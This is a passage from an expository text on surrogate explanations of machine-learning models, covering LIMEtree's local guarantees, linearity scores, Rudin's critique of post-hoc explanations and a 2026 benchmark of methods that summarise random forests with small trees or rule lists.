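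It is wrong for the other three versions, where the error has risen from at most 0.05 to at least 0.16. To be correct for all eight versions, the tree needs a separate leaf for each. In general, d patches require up to 2^d leaves, which is 1,024 for ten patches and more than a million for twenty. The method therefore works best with a few large patches.

Both guarantees require the translation between the ones and zeros and the images to be deterministic and one-to-one, so that each string stands for exactly one image. The network must also always give the same output for the same image. Photographs with blacked-out patches and texts with deleted words can meet the first condition, but the usual representation of tables does not. It divides each numerical variable into ranges and records a one if a value is in the same range as the explained case and a zero otherwise. For an applicant with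 an income of 45 and a debt of 15, if the income range is 40 to 60, a zero for income could mean 10 or 200. The bank's tree T refuses this applicant at an income of 10 and accepts at 200 (if the applicant is over 21), so no single output is right for the leaf.

The experiments show both effects. With images, complete trees matched the original exactly. At two-thirds of the maximum depth, trees without overwriting were more faithful than LIME, which fits a separate linear model for each class. Overwritten trees needed three-quarters of the maximum depth to be more faithful than LIME, because they fit the other versions in each leaf less well. With tables, complete trees did not reach full fidelity, and overwriting reduced fidelity even at full depth.

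The guarantee is local because all eight versions come from one photograph. A photograph of another cat needs a new tree, and the two trees may have nothing in common. Even for the first photograph, the tree covers only the effect of blacking out these particular patches. Other patches or another covering colour could give a different tree that is just as faithful to its own set of versions. This guarantee is much narrower than that of the exact single-tree replacements for forests, which match the original on every possible input.

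The eight participants in a pilot study answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, but all of them rated LIME as easy to use and LIMEtree as difficult. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that how easy an explanation feels may be a bad measure of how well it works.

### Close to the network but further from the truth

Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate, described earlier, matched its network closely but predicted the actual costs worse than a linear model trained on them. Eshbaugh calls a linear surrogate's R² against its network the "linearity score". For a network f and a surrogate g, this is

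λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The numerator is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, and the denominator is the variance of the network's predictions. The score doesn't support conclusions about the data, because a network could learn a nearly linear function from data that follow a curve.

Eshbaugh first tried the score on artificial data that follow the curve x·sin(x), with x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the curve well (R² = 0.98), but the linearity score was −0.01. This is expected because the curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

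A surrogate can match a network closely and still do worse than a simple model of the data. In an invented example, three groups of customers have the following average costs, in thousands.

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 12 | 16 | 32 | |
| Network | 14 | 16 | 30 | 8 |
| Linear model trained on true costs | 10 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 12 | 20 | 28 | 32 |

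The network captures the curve in the costs but slightly underestimates how much they rise with age. The surrogate misses the curve because it is a straight line, and it repeats the underestimate because it was fitted to the network's predictions. The ordinary linear model misses only the curve. Despite both errors, the surrogate's linearity score is 0.84. The surrogate could not have had a smaller squared error than the ordinary linear model in this example, because a linear model fitted to the true costs has, by definition, the smallest squared error of any linear model on those cases.

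The size of the gap on the insurance data is harder to explain. Measured against the true costs, the ordinary linear model had an R² of 0.78 and the surrogate had 0.67. If all the figures described the same large population, this difference would come entirely from linear patterns in the network's errors. Those patterns would account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems too high for medical costs. Sampling error or a difference in how the models were fitted may have widened the gap.

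TREPAN's trees, in contrast, were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. A linear model has only a few coefficients to estimate, so the original data are usually enough. A tree needs many more cases to choose its lower tests, and TREPAN could generate unlimited cases and label them with a network that was more accurate than the C4.5 trees. Whether a surrogate is more or less accurate than a model trained directly on the data therefore depends on the type of model and the amount of data, and neither result is evidence about fidelity.

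In Eshbaugh's third experiment, the network learned to predict California house prices from homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then made predictions for the bottom and top 10% too. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and top groups, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. Its typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 smaller in the top group, because the network was much less accurate for the unfamiliar homes at the top and the surrogate's departures from it happened to reduce the error. In the bottom group, the linearity score fell to 0.29, so the middle group's score would have greatly overstated how well the surrogate describes the network there.

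### Rudin's objection and the reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should not rely on surrogates for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate misrepresents it somewhere. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the original model in one case in ten, and a viewer who does not know which cases these are cannot fully trust any of its explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes harsher critics, who call such explanations "fool's gold" and consider them rationalisations that only seem to provide understanding.

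Anyone who has both models can answer part of this objection by running them on the case in question and checking whether the predictions agree. A bank that shows R as a picture of T could have its software warn the viewer when the trees differ, as they do for 40 applicants in 200.

But R can match T's prediction and still show the wrong reason for it. T and R both refuse an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 15. R's diagram suggests that only a higher income would help, although T would also accept this applicant with a debt of 10 or less. The warning would not appear, and the applicant would get incomplete advice.

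Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did as well. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A surrogate could then reproduce its predictions fairly well using a rule about race that the program doesn't contain. The same problem affects displays like Di Castro and Bertini's, which rank variables by their importance in the surrogate tree, because their importance in the original model may be quite different. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

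Anyone who can run the original model on artificial cases can test whether it uses race. TREPAN draws each variable independently, which makes its cases less realistic but also removes the correlation between race and criminal history. If the original ignores race, its predictions for these cases will be unrelated to race, and a surrogate trained on enough of them should not use it. A more direct test is to change only a defendant's race and see whether the prediction changes. ProPublica could not do this because the program it studied was proprietary.

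*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) disagrees with Rudin on principle. Scientists routinely learn from models they know to be false in some respects, and a simplified account of an opaque model can be useful in the same way if it is "properly bounded and validated". Models that people can read directly are also simplifications, but of the world rather than of another model.

The comparison with science is fair only if the user knows what the simplification leaves out. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows that the result will be wrong for a feather. A learning algorithm determines what a surrogate tree omits, and nobody knows what that is until someone measures it. A viewer can't tell from an overall fidelity of 90% whether a particular case is affected. The fidelity of each leaf and a list of the regions where the models disagree are more useful because they let the viewer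 check. How much disagreement is acceptable depends on the use. An analyst looking for the main pattern in a bank's decisions can tolerate errors that would be unfair to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused the loan.

Rudin's objection is strongest when a readable model predicts as well as the opaque one. Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences is as accurate as COMPAS. A court that used this list would not need a surrogate, since anyone could read the rules that produced the prediction.

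## One small model standing for a random forest

A person can read the diagram of any single tree in a random forest, but there are usually hundreds of trees, and the forest's prediction is their majority vote or, for numbers, their average. The learning algorithm makes the trees differ by giving each one a random sample of the training cases and choosing each test from a random selection of the variables. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *An Overview of Recent Interpretability and Explainability Approaches for Tree-Based Ensembles*, point out that this variety makes a forest more accurate but spreads the logic behind a prediction over many paths.

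A small model can imitate a forest's predictions, as TREPAN does for a neural network, or reuse the forest's own tests. In 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods of both kinds on forests of 500 trees. They also included a reference tree trained on the real outcomes. They used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public datasets, of which 28 had numerical outcomes and 39 had classes. They did not test exact replacements such as born-again trees.

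### Three routes from a forest to a small model

The most direct method is to fit a readable model to the forest's predictions. The "imitation tree" in the comparison does this with the CART algorithm. SLIM also builds a tree but puts a linear model in each leaf instead of a single value. If a forest predicts that house prices rise steadily with floor area, SLIM can reproduce this with one sloping line, while an ordinary tree needs many small steps.

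Another approach is to use a typical tree. The most representative tree (MRT) is the tree in the forest with the smallest average distance from all the others. An artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree built from the forest's tests. Kronziel's *Artificial Representative Trees as Interpretable Surrogates for Random Forests* gives the algorithm for building one. The algorithm builds every one-test tree it can from the forest's tests and keeps the one most similar to the forest. It then tries every way of adding one more test, and continues until the similarity stops improving.

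One can also extract rules. The method inTrees takes paths from the forest's trees, removes unnecessary conditions and arranges the best rules in a list. The first rule that applies to a case gives the prediction. In this form, the bank's tree T needs only three lines:

1. If income is up to 30 and debt is above 10, refuse.
2. If income is above 30 and age is up to 21, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

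Three other rule methods train a second set of trees on the forest's predictions and take their rules from those.

| Method | How it uses the forest | What the viewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fits its predictions | One weighted sum of the variables |
| Imitation tree | Fits its predictions | A CART tree |
| CTree, MOB | Fit its predictions | A tree that chooses variables by statistical tests |
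| SLIM, GUIDE | Fit its predictions | A tree with a linear model in each leaf |
| MRT | Picks one of its trees | That tree, unchanged |
| ART | Reuses its tests | A new, small tree |
| inTrees | Extracts rules from its trees | An ordered list of rules |
| SIRUS | Fits its predictions | A weighted sum of frequent rules |
| Node harvest | Fits its predictions | A weighted average of overlapping rules |
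| RuleFit | Fits its predictions | A weighted sum of rules and variables |

ART and inTrees use the real outcomes to set the prediction of each leaf or rule, so neither aims directly at the forest's predictions.

Mairhöfer and colleagues required most of the trees to have at least 10% of the training cases in each leaf, so each of these trees could have at most ten leaves. They set similar limits for inTrees and RuleFit, but none for MRT, because it is an existing tree.

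### Agreement in predictions and in variables

The comparison uses the disagreement rate for datasets with classes. For numerical outcomes, it uses the root mean squared error, the typical size of the gap between the small model's predictions and the forest's.

Structural similarity depends on which variables the models use. Mairhöfer and colleagues compare the small model with each tree in the forest, calculate the share of variables that only one of the two uses, and average the results. T tests income, age and debt, while R tests only income, so they differ on two of the three variables and their distance is 2/3.

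This measure cannot replace fidelity. Suppose a tree tests only income, like R, but makes the opposite decision about every applicant. Its structural distance from R is still 0. Similarly, in one of the simulations, which had only two variables, ten methods had a structural distance of 0 from the forest because they used both variables, even though some matched its predictions better than others.

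A more detailed version of the measure also considers where in the tree a variable appears. Mairhöfer and colleagues use it to pick the MRT. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, give the formula. Each variable v gets a usage score

U(v) = (1/D) × Σ 1/2^(l − 1)

The sum covers all the tests of v in the tree, l is the level of the test (1 at the top), and D is the level of the deepest test. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

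The lender from the earlier example accepts anyone with a home or a guarantor. If the tree tests home ownership first, the scores are 1/2 for the home and 1/4 for the guarantor. If it tests the guarantor first, the scores are swapped. The distance between these trees is (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 1/8, but their predictions are always the same. Structural similarity is therefore a separate test, useful for checking whether a small model bases its predictions on the same variables as the forest.

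The comparison also includes the number of tests, conditions or coefficients in each model. In the simulations, where the researchers know which variables affect the outcome, it includes the number of relevant and irrelevant variables each model uses. These variable counts measure how well the small model identifies what affects the outcome, not how well it matches the forest, whose predictions may depend on irrelevant variables.

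### Irrelevant variables

One simulation imitates a faulty digital display. Seven variables record whether each of a digit's seven bars is lit, and each value has a 10% chance of being wrong. The models predict the digit after training on 200 cases. A harder version adds 17 irrelevant variables.

MRT came closest to the forest's predictions in the version without irrelevant variables. With the 17 irrelevant variables included, the reference tree came closest, ahead of the tree trained to imitate the forest. The published ranking does not give the size of that gap, which may be small because both trees use the same algorithm and the same 200 cases. Still, the result shows that training a tree on a forest's predictions does not guarantee the closest match to them.

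MRT used most of the 17 irrelevant variables, while inTrees used none and still covered most of the relevant ones. Kronziel explains that a tree from the forest is vulnerable to this because each test has to use one of a few randomly selected variables, which are sometimes all irrelevant. With 24 variables, the usual setting is to select four (the square root of 24, rounded down). The probability that all four are irrelevant is (17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 22%.

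Such a test can even appear at the top of the tree, where viewers expect the most important variable. In *Construction of Artificial Most Representative Trees by Minimizing Tree-Based Distance Measures*, Laabs, Kronziel and colleagues proposed ART to avoid this problem. ART rarely uses irrelevant variables, partly because Boruta, a separate statistical procedure, removes variables that seem unimportant before the tree is built. ART's small size also limits what it can predict. It had two to five tests in the classification simulations, and a tree with five tests has six leaves, so it can predict at most six of the ten digits.

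The largest simulation has 5,000 training cases and 100 variables, of which only eight affect the outcome. The table shows the median number of variables that five of the methods used.

| Method | Relevant variables used (of 8) | Irrelevant variables used (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Node harvest | 7 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 5 | 0 |
| Linear model | 8 | 22 |
| MRT | 8 | 92 |

MRT, which had up to 671 tests here, matched the forest's use of variables better than any other method, but its predictions were the furthest from the forest's. Both results make sense if most trees in the forest use nearly all the irrelevant variables. A tree that uses them all would then be typical of the forest. But the forest averages the predictions of 500 trees, so the effects of tests on irrelevant variables largely cancel out, which cannot happen in a single tree.

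Node harvest came closest to the forest's predictions in this simulation and used no irrelevant variables, but it needed up to 103 tests across the regression simulations, compared with three or four for ART.

### Failures and rankings on small datasets

RuleFit failed in five of the 100 runs of the easier digit simulation, with an error message that a class had one case or none. The shortage probably arises in the forest's predictions, which RuleFit uses as its training answers. If the forest almost never predicts an 8, for example, RuleFit has almost no 8s to learn from. Mairhöfer and colleagues instead attribute the shortage to having only 200 cases for ten classes. But if the digits are equally common, each has about 20 training cases, and a random sample would almost never contain fewer than two of any digit.

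A tic-tac-toe benchmark dataset supports this explanation. It has 958 cases and only two classes, yet RuleFit failed with the same error in all ten rounds of cross-validation. Unless the software had some other fault, the forest must have predicted the same class for nearly every training case. A single leaf would then match the forest's predictions almost perfectly.

SLIM also had trouble with small samples. Its software failed to make predictions in 16 of 40 rounds on four of the five smallest datasets with numerical outcomes. These four had 97 to 203 cases, and on the smallest, only three of the ten rounds worked. ART found no usable variables in four of ten rounds on a heart-disease dataset with 55 cases.

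For classification, Mairhöfer and colleagues looked at which methods agreed best with the forest on datasets of different kinds:

| Group of 13 datasets | Best average agreement with the forest |
|---|---|
| Fewest cases (55 to 210) | inTrees |
| Most cases (569 to 5,000) | Imitation tree |
| Fewest variables | CTree |
| Most variables | inTrees |

They suggest that a tree trained on the forest's predictions benefits from larger samples, while inTrees can express combinations of variables in short rules. But they call these patterns descriptive, and neither the number of classes nor the ratio of variables to cases consistently explained the results. The rankings for the smallest datasets are especially uncertain. Ten-fold cross-validation on 55 cases puts only five or six in each test, so one case changes that test's disagreement rate by 17 to 20 percentage points. Even with 210 cases, one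 case changes it by almost five points.

### Results on the 67 benchmark datasets

No method was best for every purpose. The table shows which had the best results overall.

| Aim | Numerical outcomes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Match the forest's use of variables | MRT | MRT |
| Keep the model small | ART | ART, with CTree close |
| Predict the real outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

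SLIM was the closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. The plain linear model was among the three closest on 14 of the 28 but beat SLIM on only three. When the two are about equally close, Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear model, because one set of coefficients is easier to interpret than a different set in each leaf. SLIM's trees look small only because the size measure ignores those coefficients. A SLIM tree with five leaves and 20 variables can have 105 numbers in its leaves, with 20 coefficients and a constant in each.

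For classification, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest, followed by CTree and the imitation tree. This is surprising because inTrees chooses its rules by how well they fit the real outcomes, while the other two learn from the forest's predictions. But in the regression simulations, where outcomes are numerical, inTrees was among the methods that agreed least with the forest.

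ART was consistently small but did not generally match the forest best. In a few early simulations, Kronziel found that ARTs had smaller prediction errors than ordinary decision trees, although the decision trees were closer to the forest's predictions. This suggests using an ART as a model in its own right. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 datasets. On nearly all of them, ARTs trained on different parts of the data used the same variables more consistently than ordinary trees did. The ordinary trees predicted slightly better on some datasets. An organisation that retrains its model often may accept slightly worse predictions in return for more stable diagrams.

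### Limits of the comparison

The main results are ranks, which don't show how closely any model matches the forest. A method that disagrees with the forest on 30% of cases still ranks first if the other two disagree on 31% and 32%. The ranks would be the same if the rates were 1%, 10% and 50%. Mairhöfer and colleagues plot the absolute disagreement for each dataset in an appendix, and those plots are the place to start when choosing a method for a similar dataset.

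Missing results also affect the ranks. Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes, mostly because of numerical errors in its software. ART and RuleFit each exceeded the 24-hour limit in every round on two large datasets. The medians behind the ranks use only the rounds that worked, so a method that fails in every round on a dataset is not ranked on it. Six methods were not tested on classification. The linear model and SIRUS did not suit most of the classification datasets, and the software for the other four, including SLIM and node harvest, did not support classification.

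Mairhöfer and colleagues used recommended or default settings rather than tuning the methods to each dataset. This treats the methods alike, but other settings could change how they rank. The forests were also coarser than many used in practice, because their trees generally stopped splitting groups with less than 10% of the training cases. A forest with deeper trees can make finer distinctions, so a model with ten leaves would probably match it less well.

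### Several representative trees

Kronziel and colleagues tested whether a few trees can represent a forest when one cannot. They divided the forest's 500 trees into one to ten clusters of similar trees, took an MRT or built an ART for each cluster, and averaged the predictions of these representative trees. They then measured the mean squared difference between this average and the forest's predictions in two simulations and on 19 datasets with numerical outcomes.

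Using more trees generally brought the predictions closer to the forest's. In the simulations, ARTs came closer to the forest's predictions than the same number of MRTs, especially when there were only a few trees. MRTs were closer on most of the real datasets, but ARTs had fewer leaves in total. The ART comparison covers only 14 of the 19 datasets because some runs on the other five exceeded a 15-hour limit.

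Much of the improvement comes from averaging alone. Suppose one picks k trees at random from a forest of 500. For any case, the expected squared difference between their average prediction and the forest's is

(v / k) × (500 − k) / 499

where v is the variance of the 500 trees' predictions for that case. For one tree this is v, and for ten trees it is 0.098v, so ten random trees reduce the squared difference by about 90%. Kronziel and colleagues included random trees as a control. With larger numbers of trees, these often did about as well as MRTs.

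Another control tested whether the clusters were useful. The researchers divided the forest's trees at random into groups of about equal size and built an ART for each. ARTs from clusters of similar trees were closer to the forest than ARTs from random groups in the simulations and often on the real datasets, though the advantage was small on some. Grouping similar trees therefore seems to improve fidelity beyond the effect of averaging, but it did not consistently make the predictions more accurate.

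A viewer following a prediction from ten trees has to read ten paths and average the results. Kronziel and colleagues did not test whether people can do this, and they say user studies are needed.

### Showing clusters of trees

Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) also group similar trees in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, but their software displays the clusters instead of replacing the forest with a few trees. They argue that a single summary tree can hide rare but meaningful decision paths, and that hundreds of separate diagrams are too many to take in.

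Their distance between trees takes account of thresholds, which the structural measures above ignore. It treats each path as a rule that gives every variable a range. For each rule in one tree, the software finds the closest rule in the other tree that predicts the same class. The distance between two ranges is

1 − (length of the overlap) / (length of the longer range)

The software averages this over all the variables and then over the rules of the first tree. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 100 and a copy of T has an income threshold of 32 instead of 30. The ranges for low incomes are 0 to 30 and 0 to 32, so the distance between them is 1 − 30/32 = 0.063. For high incomes, the distance is 1 − 68/70 = 0.029. The other two variables have identical ranges, so the distance between the trees is about 0.015. But if 20% of the applicants had incomes between 30 and 32, the trees could make different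 predictions for all of them. Trees in a tight cluster can therefore still make different predictions.

The software draws two pictures of each cluster. The Feature Plot has a row for each level of the trees, with wider blocks for the variables that the trees test more often at that level. The Rule Plot starts from the most central tree in the cluster and assigns every rule from the other trees to the most similar rule in the central tree. Darker areas show the ranges that more rules share. No tree is left out, and the viewer can also open the diagram of any tree.

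Sondag and colleagues require the display to represent the forest faithfully, but they did not measure its fidelity. They evaluated it with a case study and two users. The case study used a dataset of glass samples with six classes, on which the forest was 84% accurate. The display showed that most trees in two clusters tested barium first, while those in a third started with a wider mix of variables. A single representative tree would not show this difference.

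The two users were experts who regularly work with machine learning. One of their tasks was to judge how well the clusters represented the forest. The less experienced user was unsure how to do this, but the other had no difficulty. Both gave the software above-average usability scores, but neither those scores nor a user's impression can show whether the clusters represent the forest's predictions.

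A direct test would be easy to add because the software already has the central tree of each cluster. It could let these trees vote, weight each vote by the number of trees in the cluster, and count how often the result matches the forest's prediction on new cases. It could also report how often the trees within each cluster agree with their central tree. Viewers would then know which clusters need a closer look because the central tree describes them poorly.
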